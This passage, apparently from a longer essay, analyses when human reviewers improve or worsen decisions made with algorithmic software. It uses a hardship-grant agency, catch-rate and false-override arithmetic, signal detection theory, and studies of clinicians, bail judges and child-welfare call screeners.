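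Kahneman, who had spent a career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them, with quick, clear feedback. There are usually warning signs before a burning building collapses, whereas public information can hardly predict a share price because traders would already have acted on it. Larrick and Feiler link the two conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, writing that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

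Confidence cannot replace these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain when making them. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise looking at a person's environment and opportunities to learn rather than how sure the person feels.

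A 1992 review of professions by James Shanteau found real expertise in groups including livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors. Those who performed poorly despite their experience included court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and psychiatrists, all of whom make discretionary decisions about people.

Collins points out in *Expertise* that recruiters and admissions officers typically don't find out how the people they choose perform, and that judges get no rapid feedback on parole decisions. A bail judge could learn within months whether released defendants returned to court, but only if the court tells the judge.

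The hardship officer is in a worse position, and can easily take the silence of refused applicants as a sign that the refusals were sound. Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of misleading feedback, in which a doctor early in the twentieth century seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but was infecting them by feeling each patient's tongue without washing hands in between. The hardship officer could not learn how much weight gambling should carry even from accurate feedback, since no outcome shows it.

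The same gap weakens the case for the software. Klein's side of the debate insists that a formula needs, among other things, a reliable and measurable outcome, an adequate list of factors, and conditions that don't change much. Hardship software has at best a stand-in for the outcome, such as past decisions or later evictions. We can't treat either the officer or the software as an expert in how to weigh an illness against savings.

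Reviewers can still be skilled at parts of the job. Kahneman and Klein found that professionals are usually expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A hardship officer who phones a landlord about a doubtful letter learns the truth the same day, and after a few hundred such calls may become good at judging these letters. Klein also counts recognising that a case is abnormal as a mark of expertise. An experienced officer's sense that something about a file is odd is therefore reason enough to make enquiries, even if the officer can't explain it, but not to override the decision until those enquiries have turned something up.

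### Whether explanations close the gap

One possible remedy is to show reviewers how the software works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used two factors for some participants and eight for others, and only some could see how much weight the model gave each factor.

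Participants who saw the weights of the two-factor model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of a model with eight hidden weights. In the first experiment, participants with a model did better on ordinary apartments than those without one, but they would have done even better by accepting its predictions unchanged.

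The most important result was that participants who could see the model's weights corrected a large mistake less than participants who could not. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. It had missed an interaction between bedrooms and bathrooms that most people who have lived in an apartment could point out. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted participants from the odd layout.

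Their later experiments support that explanation. When participants estimated every price before hearing of the model, the ones who were then shown its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. When an on-screen note pointed out the strange layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. A trained officer might do better than these participants, who earned a few dollars for pricing a dozen apartments. But participants did worst when they could see eight weights, and the officer has fifteen to consider.

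Later research has not shown that explanations generally help. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes the earlier results as conflicting and finds too little evidence on explanations that list the influence of each factor, particularly for data in tables, which hardship software uses.

An explanation can seem to help reviewers without helping them find errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, written explanations raised the share of cases in which participants rightly followed or rightly rejected the AI's advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people override, was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain came from people following correct advice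 more often. At an agency whose software is usually right, this would improve the statistics without helping the applicants harmed by the software's errors.

Fluent explanations may be worse than none. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model's explanations made people rely more on predictions without making people more accurate. Fewer participants outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent. Help from an AI can also fail where a person's judgement matters most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers greatly improved their accuracy on the questions the model had got right, but made no meaningful difference on those it had got wrong.

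Explanations have done better when they direct people to evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants checked factual claims with an AI's help. Explanations that quoted relevant parts of the evidence and said how each part bore on the verdict did not lead people to accept wrong verdicts more often than no explanation did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which covers a fact-checking experiment with apparently the same design, reports that some participants found the AI's errors by comparing its explanation with the evidence. This is modest support, since an explanation should do more than avoid making people's judgments worse, and *Show me the evidence* warns that an explanation could mislead by quoting selectively.

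Feedback may matter as much as the explanation. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI, comparing each team with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Teams did clearly worse than the better one alone when people received explanations but never learned the right answers. When people received both explanations and feedback, teams tended to do better, though the estimate was uncertain. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

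A hardship agency can apply these results more easily to facts than to weights. It can show that the software counted a partner's wage, name the record the wage came from, and later tell the officer whether the partner had moved out. It can also show that gambling took 12 points off the score, but the officer has nothing to compare the 12 points with, and the agency will never be able to say whether 10 would have been right.

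### The parts of the decision that stay checkable

An officer who can't check how the software weighed fifteen factors can still check whether it has the right value for each one. This takes fifteen separate comparisons between a value on the screen and a document in the file, however many ways the factors interact, and the officer doesn't have to hold the results in mind together. If a value is wrong, the officer can correct it and run the calculation again instead of guessing how much the error mattered.

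Facts that the software never received are harder to notice, because nothing on the screen shows that they are missing. Meyer (2024) observes in *Doing AI* that data never fully represent reality, since people record only parts of it. The officer should therefore read the file before looking at the explanation, and check it for facts that the software has no field for. The Hodgkin's study suggests recording most such facts in a standard form and combining them by a fixed procedure, instead of letting them influence an overall impression. The officer should go straight to an override only for a true "broken leg", meaning a rare fact that is decisive by itself.

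Forbidden factors, such as the child's disability allowance, are easy to find if the software lists what it used, but stand-ins for them are much harder to spot. If the law bars the agency from considering ethnicity but the software uses postcodes, the officer will see a harmless-looking postcode in every file. Someone would have to compare results across thousands of applicants to discover that postcodes were standing in for ethnicity.

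An officer can test part of the weighing by comparing similar cases. The officer may not know how much €1,000 of extra debt should count, but knows that it should not make a needy applicant less deserving. If the software grants one application and refuses another that differs only in having more debt, the difference needs explaining. Dawes makes a related point about the Denver bullets. All but eight were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and safety, so any sensible set of weights would have chosen one of those eight. Similarly, if the agency paid someone who was better off than the roofer on every factor, no sensible set of weights can justify refusing the roofer.

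Such comparisons become scarcer as the number of factors grows. Suppose the roofer is typical on every factor, so that half of all applicants are better off on each, and the factors are unrelated. With five factors, about 20,000 ÷ 2<sup>5</sup> = 625 of a year's applicants would be better off on all of them. With fifteen, the expected number is 20,000 ÷ 2<sup>15</sup>, or about 0.6. The officer would probably find more matches in practice, because hardships tend to occur together: illness reduces income, and low income leads to debt. Software could search for matches in seconds, but most of the cases it found would be better off than the roofer on some factors and worse off on others, such as an applicant with more debt but no children. The officer would still have to weigh the factors to decide which applicant had the better claim.

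## Calculating when overrides make decisions better

An officer who compares the software's facts with the documents will catch some of its mistakes, but will also sometimes misread a letter, or believe a false one, and override a correct recommendation. Review makes decisions more accurate only if officers correct more errors than they introduce, and an agency needs three numbers to work out whether they do.

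### Mended and spoiled decisions

Let e be the software's error rate, meaning the share of its recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate h is the share of wrong recommendations that officers override, and the false override rate f is the share of right ones that they override. If the only possible decisions are grant and refuse, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision, and overriding a right one always produces a wrong decision. Officers therefore mend a share e·h of all decisions and spoil a share (1 − e)·f. Review changes the share of right decisions by

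e·h − (1 − e)·f

which is positive only if

h/f > (1 − e)/e

Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of the agency's 20,000 cases, and officers override 40% of the wrong recommendations and 3% of the right ones. They correct 400 of the 1,000 wrong recommendations but replace 570 of the 19,000 right ones with wrong decisions. The agency ends up with 170 more wrong decisions than if it had accepted every recommendation without review. This happens even though officers are about 13 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, because there are 19 times as many right ones.

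If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, the same officers correct 800 wrong decisions and overturn 540 right ones, a net gain of 260. Their overrides break even when the software's error rate is about 7%.

| Software error rate | h/f needed to break even | Mended | Spoiled | Net change in right decisions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 4 | 1,600 | 480 | +1,120 |
| 10% | 9 | 800 | 540 | +260 |
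| 5% | 19 | 400 | 570 | −170 |
| 2% | 49 | 160 | 588 | −428 |

Better software therefore makes it harder for review to improve decisions. If an agency halves its software's error rate from 10% to 5% and leaves the review unchanged, wrong decisions fall from 1,740 to 1,170. The agency may be pleased with that drop, but it would make only 1,000 wrong decisions if it stopped the review. Review could add more than these 170 errors, because an upgrade probably removes the most obvious mistakes first and leaves the ones that officers are less likely to catch.

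Even a very high catch rate may not make decisions better overall. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that officers are right about 89% of the time, the software is right about 94% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An officer who decided every file afresh would catch 89% of the software's errors but also override 11% of its correct recommendations. This would correct 1,068 decisions and introduce 2,068 new errors.

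An agency can also apply the rule without knowing any of the three rates, by checking whether more than half of its officers' overrides were right. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that when the software is more accurate than the person, and the final decision follows their shared answer whenever they agree, the combination is more accurate than either alone only if more than half of the overrides are right. The officers in the first example made 970 overrides, of which 41% were right. Checking a sample of those takes much less work than checking a sample of all 20,000 files, and a court could do the same with judges who overrule a risk score. To estimate h and f, the agency would have to place known errors among the real cases.

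This calculation has two limits. First, if the officer also sets the amount of the grant, an override can replace one wrong answer with another, and review achieves less than the formula implies. Second, the calculation requires someone to determine which recommendations were wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, note that researchers who want to measure how well people detect unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. Measuring how well reviewers detect weighing errors likewise requires a standard for how much each factor should count. An agency could let a panel of senior officers decide how much the roofer's gambling should count, but h would then measure how often reviewers agree with the panel.

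### Sensitivity and criterion

Two officers can have different catch rates because one is more perceptive, or only because one overrides more often. Langer and colleagues propose using signal detection theory to separate these two causes. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well they tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and their criterion is how much evidence of an error they require before they override.

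Imagine that every file leaves the officer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, since some right recommendations look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The officer overrides whenever the suspicion passes a certain level. In the basic model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. This distance, d′, can be calculated from the two rates:

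d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A catch rate of 40% becomes −0.25 and a false override rate of 3% becomes −1.88, so d′ is 1.63. If d′ were zero, the officer could not tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and h would equal f. Overriding 3% of files would then correct 30 wrong recommendations and overturn 570 right ones.

The next table shows what happens if an officer with a d′ of 1.63 becomes more or less willing to override while the software is wrong in 5% of cases.

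| False override rate | Catch rate | Mended | Spoiled | Net change in right decisions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 64% | 635 | 1,900 | −1,265 |
| 3% | 40% | 400 | 570 | −170 |
| 1% | 24% | 242 | 190 | +52 |
| 0.5% | 17% | 171 | 95 | +76 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 72 | 19 | +53 |

The officer is equally perceptive in every row. If an agency tells officers to be more critical without giving them better evidence, it moves them up the table and does harm. Requiring officers to name the fact that justifies an override probably moves them down the table.

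The best criterion is to override only when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. Since there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, the officer needs evidence that is at least 19 times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. An officer who applied this criterion would catch only 16% of the errors but would give the agency 77 more right decisions a year. If the software were wrong in 10% of cases, the best criterion would add 317 right decisions. If it were wrong in 2%, the gain would be about 10, which hardly justifies reading 20,000 files.

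Even that small gain is optimistic, because it assumes that officers almost never override by accident. If tiredness and misread documents made them override 1% of correct recommendations, then at a 2% system error rate they would have to catch 49% of the errors to break even.

An agency that tracks only the share of right decisions can miss a change in officers' threshold for overriding. The officers with false override rates of 1% and 0.1% make almost the same share of right decisions, but the first overrides 432 recommendations and the second 91. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that researchers miss such shifts when they measure only performance and agreement with the AI. It reports that some ways of presenting an AI's help shift people's thresholds, while systems that help people evaluate hypotheses leave their thresholds about where they would be without AI.

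### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far a wrong refusal has counted the same as a wrong grant, but most people would say leaving an injured tenant to be evicted is worse than paying €1,500 to somebody who could have managed without it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general rule for finding the best criterion: multiply (1 − e)/e by what is at stake when the recommendation is right, then divide by what is at stake when it is wrong.

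Suppose the agency considers a wrong refusal four times as bad as a wrong grant. When the software recommends refusal, a good override prevents a wrong refusal and a bad override causes a wrong grant, so at a 5% error rate h/f needs to exceed only 19 ÷ 4 = 4.75. When the software recommends a grant, a good override prevents a wrong grant and a bad one causes a wrong refusal, so h/f must exceed 19 × 4 = 76.

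If half the 20,000 recommendations are refusals and half are grants, and the officers override wrong and right recommendations at the usual rates of 40% and 3%, they correct 200 wrong recommendations and overturn 285 right ones in each half. If a wrong grant counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong refusal as 4, reviewing the refusals reduces harm by 4 × 200 − 285 = 515 units, while reviewing the grants increases it by 4 × 285 − 200 = 940. Reviewing everything therefore increases harm by 425 units. Reviewing only the refusals reduces harm by 515 units, although it increases the number of wrong decisions by 85.

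The agency should therefore ask its officers to use different criteria for the two recommendations, or let the grants go out unreviewed. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) finds that anyone working with a yes-or-no system does best with two criteria, because they should lean towards whichever answer the system gave. Officers who worry about blame may do the opposite of what this calculation supports, and examine grants more closely than refusals. The figure of four is also a choice. An agency that cared more about fraud could choose one quarter, and by the same arithmetic it should then review only the grants.

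### Where sensitivity comes from

A reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones only by having information the software lacks or by making better use of the information available to both. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses a model of human–AI teams based on these two differences, in information and in capability.

Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 applications that look identical in its data, and is right about 950 of them. An officer who sees only the same data cannot tell which 50 should be approved, so if the officer overrides 100 of the refusals, about 5 of the overrides will be right and 95 wrong. But suppose that 30 of those 50 applicants enclosed a doctor's letter that the software cannot use, and only 10 of the other 950 did. By overriding every refusal with a letter, the officer corrects 30 decisions and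 makes 10 wrong. The improvement comes from the officer's private information, meaning relevant facts that the software lacks, and doesn't require skill in weighing the factors.

An officer without private information can help only where the software uses the shared data badly. If the software is wrong about more than half of an identifiable group of files, an officer who recognises the group can reduce errors by reversing every recommendation in it. The apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom was an example, since the model's mistake was visible in the two factors it used. An officer who has the same data as the software and is less accurate on every type of file cannot help on average, because each override replaces a more reliable answer with a less reliable one.

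A reviewer can know something the software doesn't and still be less accurate overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such extra knowledge and applies it to emergency doctors who decided whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. The test pairs patients whose recorded data are nearly the same, then randomly swaps the doctors' decisions within pairs. If the doctors used only the recorded data, their actual decisions should fit the patients' outcomes no better than the swapped ones. The actual decisions fitted better, so the doctors apparently knew something that was missing from a standard nine-input risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were.

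A hospital could not conclude from this that the doctors should be free to overrule the score. The test detects useful information in a person's decisions, but bad judgement in the same decisions may outweigh it. It might be better to record what the doctors noticed and add it to the score. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to estimate the most that people's decisions could add to an AI's predictions.

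Private information also has no value when it can't change the decision. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong grant, the agency should grant whenever the chance that the applicant deserves the grant exceeds 20%. Suppose the software estimates that chance at 3%, and a phone call to the landlord raises the estimate to 9%. The officer should still refuse, even though the new information is true and relevant, because 9% is below the threshold.

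In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) compared how much radiologists' opinions improved an AI model's predictions with how much they improved decisions. They used five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. When both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the X-rays on which a radiologist's opinion most improved the prediction also tended to be the ones on which it most improved the decision. The researchers then kept the readings the same but made a false alarm five times as bad as a missed condition, so that the best decision was to treat only if the probability of the condition exceeded five sixths. In 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, the radiologist's opinion would then never have changed the best decision. Across all the combinations, an average of 97% of the strongest disagreements with the model made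 no difference to the best decision.

An agency also can't tell from separate accuracy figures whether a person and a system will do well together. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers yes-or-no questions on which each party gives well-calibrated probabilities. Any rule for combining these probabilities that is guaranteed to do at least as well as the less accurate party must almost always follow the same party. To do better, the agency must know how the two parties' errors overlap. The one safe exception is to follow one party unless the other is completely certain, as the person nearly is in Meehl's broken-leg example.

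When officers double-count facts the software has also used, they can give too little weight to facts only they know. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who treats an AI's advice as independent evidence when both have drawn on the same facts. A hardship officer might read about the roofer's gambling, see that the software recommends refusal, and conclude that two separate sources support refusal, even though the software's recommendation was largely based on the gambling. A doctor's letter that should have changed the result may then seem too weak to do so. In the model, this double-counting can make a person's decisions worse with weak AI advice than with no advice. The model also shows that if the AI improves and people keep double-counting, it eventually becomes best to let the AI decide alone.

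Software that can read letters would have access to much of the information that only the hardship officer has now. The officer would still have private information from phone calls and interviews, at least until somebody typed it in.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Hedges' g expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). For decisions among fixed options, such as grant or refuse, the second figure was −0.27.

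It mattered most who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding them made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
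| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time on both tasks. To raise its accuracy by 17 points on the bird task, participants must have corrected at least 17 ÷ 27, or 63%, of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain the pattern, but they did not test it.

The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any one agency. Results varied enormously between experiments, whose participants ranged from doctors to people paid to do small online tasks. Researchers also chose the tasks, which may not resemble the work institutions do. Because the researchers needed answers they could score, the finding can't be applied to disputes about how to weigh an illness against savings.

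Berger and colleagues' reanalysis in December 2025 raised a different doubt, about whether the experiments gave participants a chance to learn. In a typical experiment, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Person and system together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants did find out (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Reviewers who learn from their results may therefore do better than the 2024 average suggests. Hardship officers mostly don't find out their results, so in that respect their job resembles the experiments where the combination did worse.

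Newer AI has not changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) reviews experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people alone or AI alone did better (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The combination did better in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments could be responsible. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the systems in it are probably older than what an agency would buy now.

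Only 171 of its 1,955 results include the AI working alone. An agency can easily leave out the same comparison if it compares reviewed decisions only with those its officers made before it adopted the software. It will probably find an improvement and may credit the review, even though the software alone might have done better.

There may also be few errors that people can catch. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was wrong and the majority of human participants right on only 8.9% of questions. Always choosing correctly between the two would have added 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. Choosing based on how confident each was added 0.4 points. The participants were members of the public and some of the questions were very hard, so specialists might have corrected more errors.

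Campagner and colleagues supply what most of this research leaves out, the raw counts behind the catch rate and the false override rate. They collected seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their counts yield these figures:

| Task | AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | h/f | h/f needed | Net change in right diagnoses |
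|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 | −46 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 | −30 |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 | +30 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 17% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 | −288 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 19% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 | −21 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 | +186 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | +775 |

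The clinicians improved on the AI in three of the seven studies, the same three in which they were more accurate than the AI when working without it. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. The two that used a real one, for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, were both among the three that showed an improvement. But these systems made far more mistakes than the hardship software. At a 5% error rate, reviewers need an h/f above 19 to improve decisions, and no group of clinicians reached 8.

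Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee MRI figures fit that explanation badly. Those radiologists caught 66% of the AI's errors, compared with 42% for the doctors who looked at colorectal lesions, but their overrides reduced the number of correct diagnoses because they also overrode a fifth of the AI's right answers. The two groups were about equally good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, with a d′ of 1.3 and 1.4. If the signal detection model holds, the radiologists could have gained about 46 correct diagnoses, instead of losing 46, by overriding the AI less often.

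## What overrides have done in courts, child welfare and admissions

These clinical studies included a correct diagnosis for each patient, so researchers could count good and bad overrides directly. Researchers who study officials can seldom do this, because nobody knows how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, or which applicants a university should have admitted. Researchers have found ways around this in field studies, but their results seem to conflict. In one city, most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled, while call screeners in a child welfare office seem to have made good decisions even when their software displayed the wrong score.

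### Sixty-two bail judges and an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, so unlike a hardship officer, they had a measurable goal.

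Lenient judges release more of the risky defendants, so comparing raw misconduct rates could make them look unskilled. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. A judge who ranked defendants' risk as the algorithm did, but released more or fewer of them, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that release rate. Any difference must come from ranking defendants better or worse than the algorithm. In signal detection terms, the method measures a judge's sensitivity separately from the criterion.

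However, judges had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so the researchers compared judges to estimate what these defendants would have done if released. The court assigned people arrested at about the same time to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar mixtures of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then fitted a straight line. The line's value at a release rate of 100% estimates the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone below the score. This estimate was 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

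Among the defendants whom the judges released, the misconduct rate was 15.9%. Releasing everyone would apparently have lowered it, to an estimated 14.7%. With 83% of defendants released, those rates imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved. The margin of error is large, and the true figure for the jailed group could be as high as 20%, but the estimate is no evidence that the judges were jailing the riskiest people.

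On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. Angelova and her co-authors estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery releasing the same number of people.

These percentages have standard errors of 6 and 14 points. The 10% is only about six of the 62 judges, and the researchers could not reliably identify them. The main result held up under several checks. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made cautious assumptions about everyone else, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the figure was 91%.

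The court's procedure limits how far the result applies elsewhere. Judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions. A judge who talks to defendants and their lawyers might learn something that justifies an override, but these judges had little opportunity to do so.

### What the better judges did differently

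Judges who did better in the first half of their cases tended to do better in the second half too, so luck alone does not explain their results. When a judge's misconduct rate was predicted from the first half to be one point above the algorithm's, it was on average 0.69 points above it in the second. Years of experience made no clear difference, and neither did sex, race, political party, a law degree or a past career as a prosecutor. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with so few judges and so many traits tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

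The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm left out, such as the pretrial officer's notes. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the algorithm's data, much as Dawes's formulas had imitated clinicians. The worse judges did worse than the model that imitated them, as Dawes would have expected, but the better judges outperformed theirs, so they were probably adding useful information that the algorithm lacked.

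The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the report, which predicted a lot. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, jailing more low-risk defendants in later cases with no detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, they attached more importance than the better judges to race and other demographic factors, and less to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail.

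A hardship agency would therefore want to know how each of its officers performs, since an average could hide a few who are very good at overriding. If 20 officers share the 20,000 files and override as often as in the earlier example, each makes about 49 overrides a year. If the agency checked all 49 for one officer and found that 41% were right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 55%. After a year, the agency still couldn't tell whether most of that officer's overrides do harm.

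### Recommendations, blame and race

A recommendation can change a judge's decision even when it adds no information about the defendant. Judges in Kentucky could already see whether each defendant's risk was low, moderate or high when a new policy in June 2011 recommended that they set no money bail for low and moderate risks. The risk calculation stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for these defendants.

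The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and attributes a 30–40% rise among defendants near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. Decisions without money bail also became about 15 percentage points more common for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges could easily have recognised these people as low-risk without software.

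Albright's explanation is that judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant committed a crime. The data fit this explanation, though some judges may instead have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted. Under either explanation, an agency can change many decisions by moving a cut-off, without anyone learning more about the cases.

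Judges responded differently to the Kentucky policy. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that an earlier paper by Albright found a widening gap between the jailing rates of Black and white defendants. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, which could widen the gap even if every judge treated all defendants alike. But judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

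Court records can also misrepresent who overrode what. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) spoke to 74 people, mostly staff of the agencies that prepare risk scores for American courts. Officers in Virginia may formally override a recommendation before the judge sees it, if they give written reasons. Many staff said they also influenced the score itself, sometimes without leaving a record. For example, Virginia's form gives credit for a job of at least 20 hours a week, and one officer saw no reason to exclude work on which the defendant paid no tax. When a judge accepts such a score, the record shows agreement with the software, even though the score partly reflects an officer's judgment.

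Virginia also gave judges risk scores for sentencing. According to Lee and colleagues, the economists Stevenson and Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. Judges also used the scores less over time, and the state did not get the public safety gains it had hoped for. The leniency may have made the predictions less effective, but that does not make it wrong, because a sentencing judge, unlike a bail judge, may pursue several aims at once. Youth can be both a sign of future crime and a reason to punish less, and a risk score reflects only the first.

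The most direct way to test a tool is to give it to judges in randomly chosen cases. Imai and colleagues did this with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool that adds up points for nine risk factors. Lee and colleagues report that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. But the tool never decided alone in the trial, so the results can't show whether the judge's overrides were good.

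### What the call screeners knew

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how officials respond to wrong scores. Staff on the county's child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

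For some families, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, for instance for past contact with child welfare, so screeners saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners ordered an investigation for almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the families they visited, investigators then offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others.

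Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They usually investigated these families about as often as families correctly shown the same score. But at the top of the scale, they investigated 57% of the families flagged by mistake for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all families flagged for it.

The screeners could check the faulty score against two sources it did not reflect. They had heard the call, whose content the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed.

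It is less certain that anyone noticed the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with the score the tool should have displayed. A screener who ignored the tool and relied on the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern, because a family with a long history looks risky to a person and also gets a high score from a tool that works properly. Following the correct score can also lead to the wrong decision, since a family may score high because of its past while the latest call describes nothing that the law counts as abuse.

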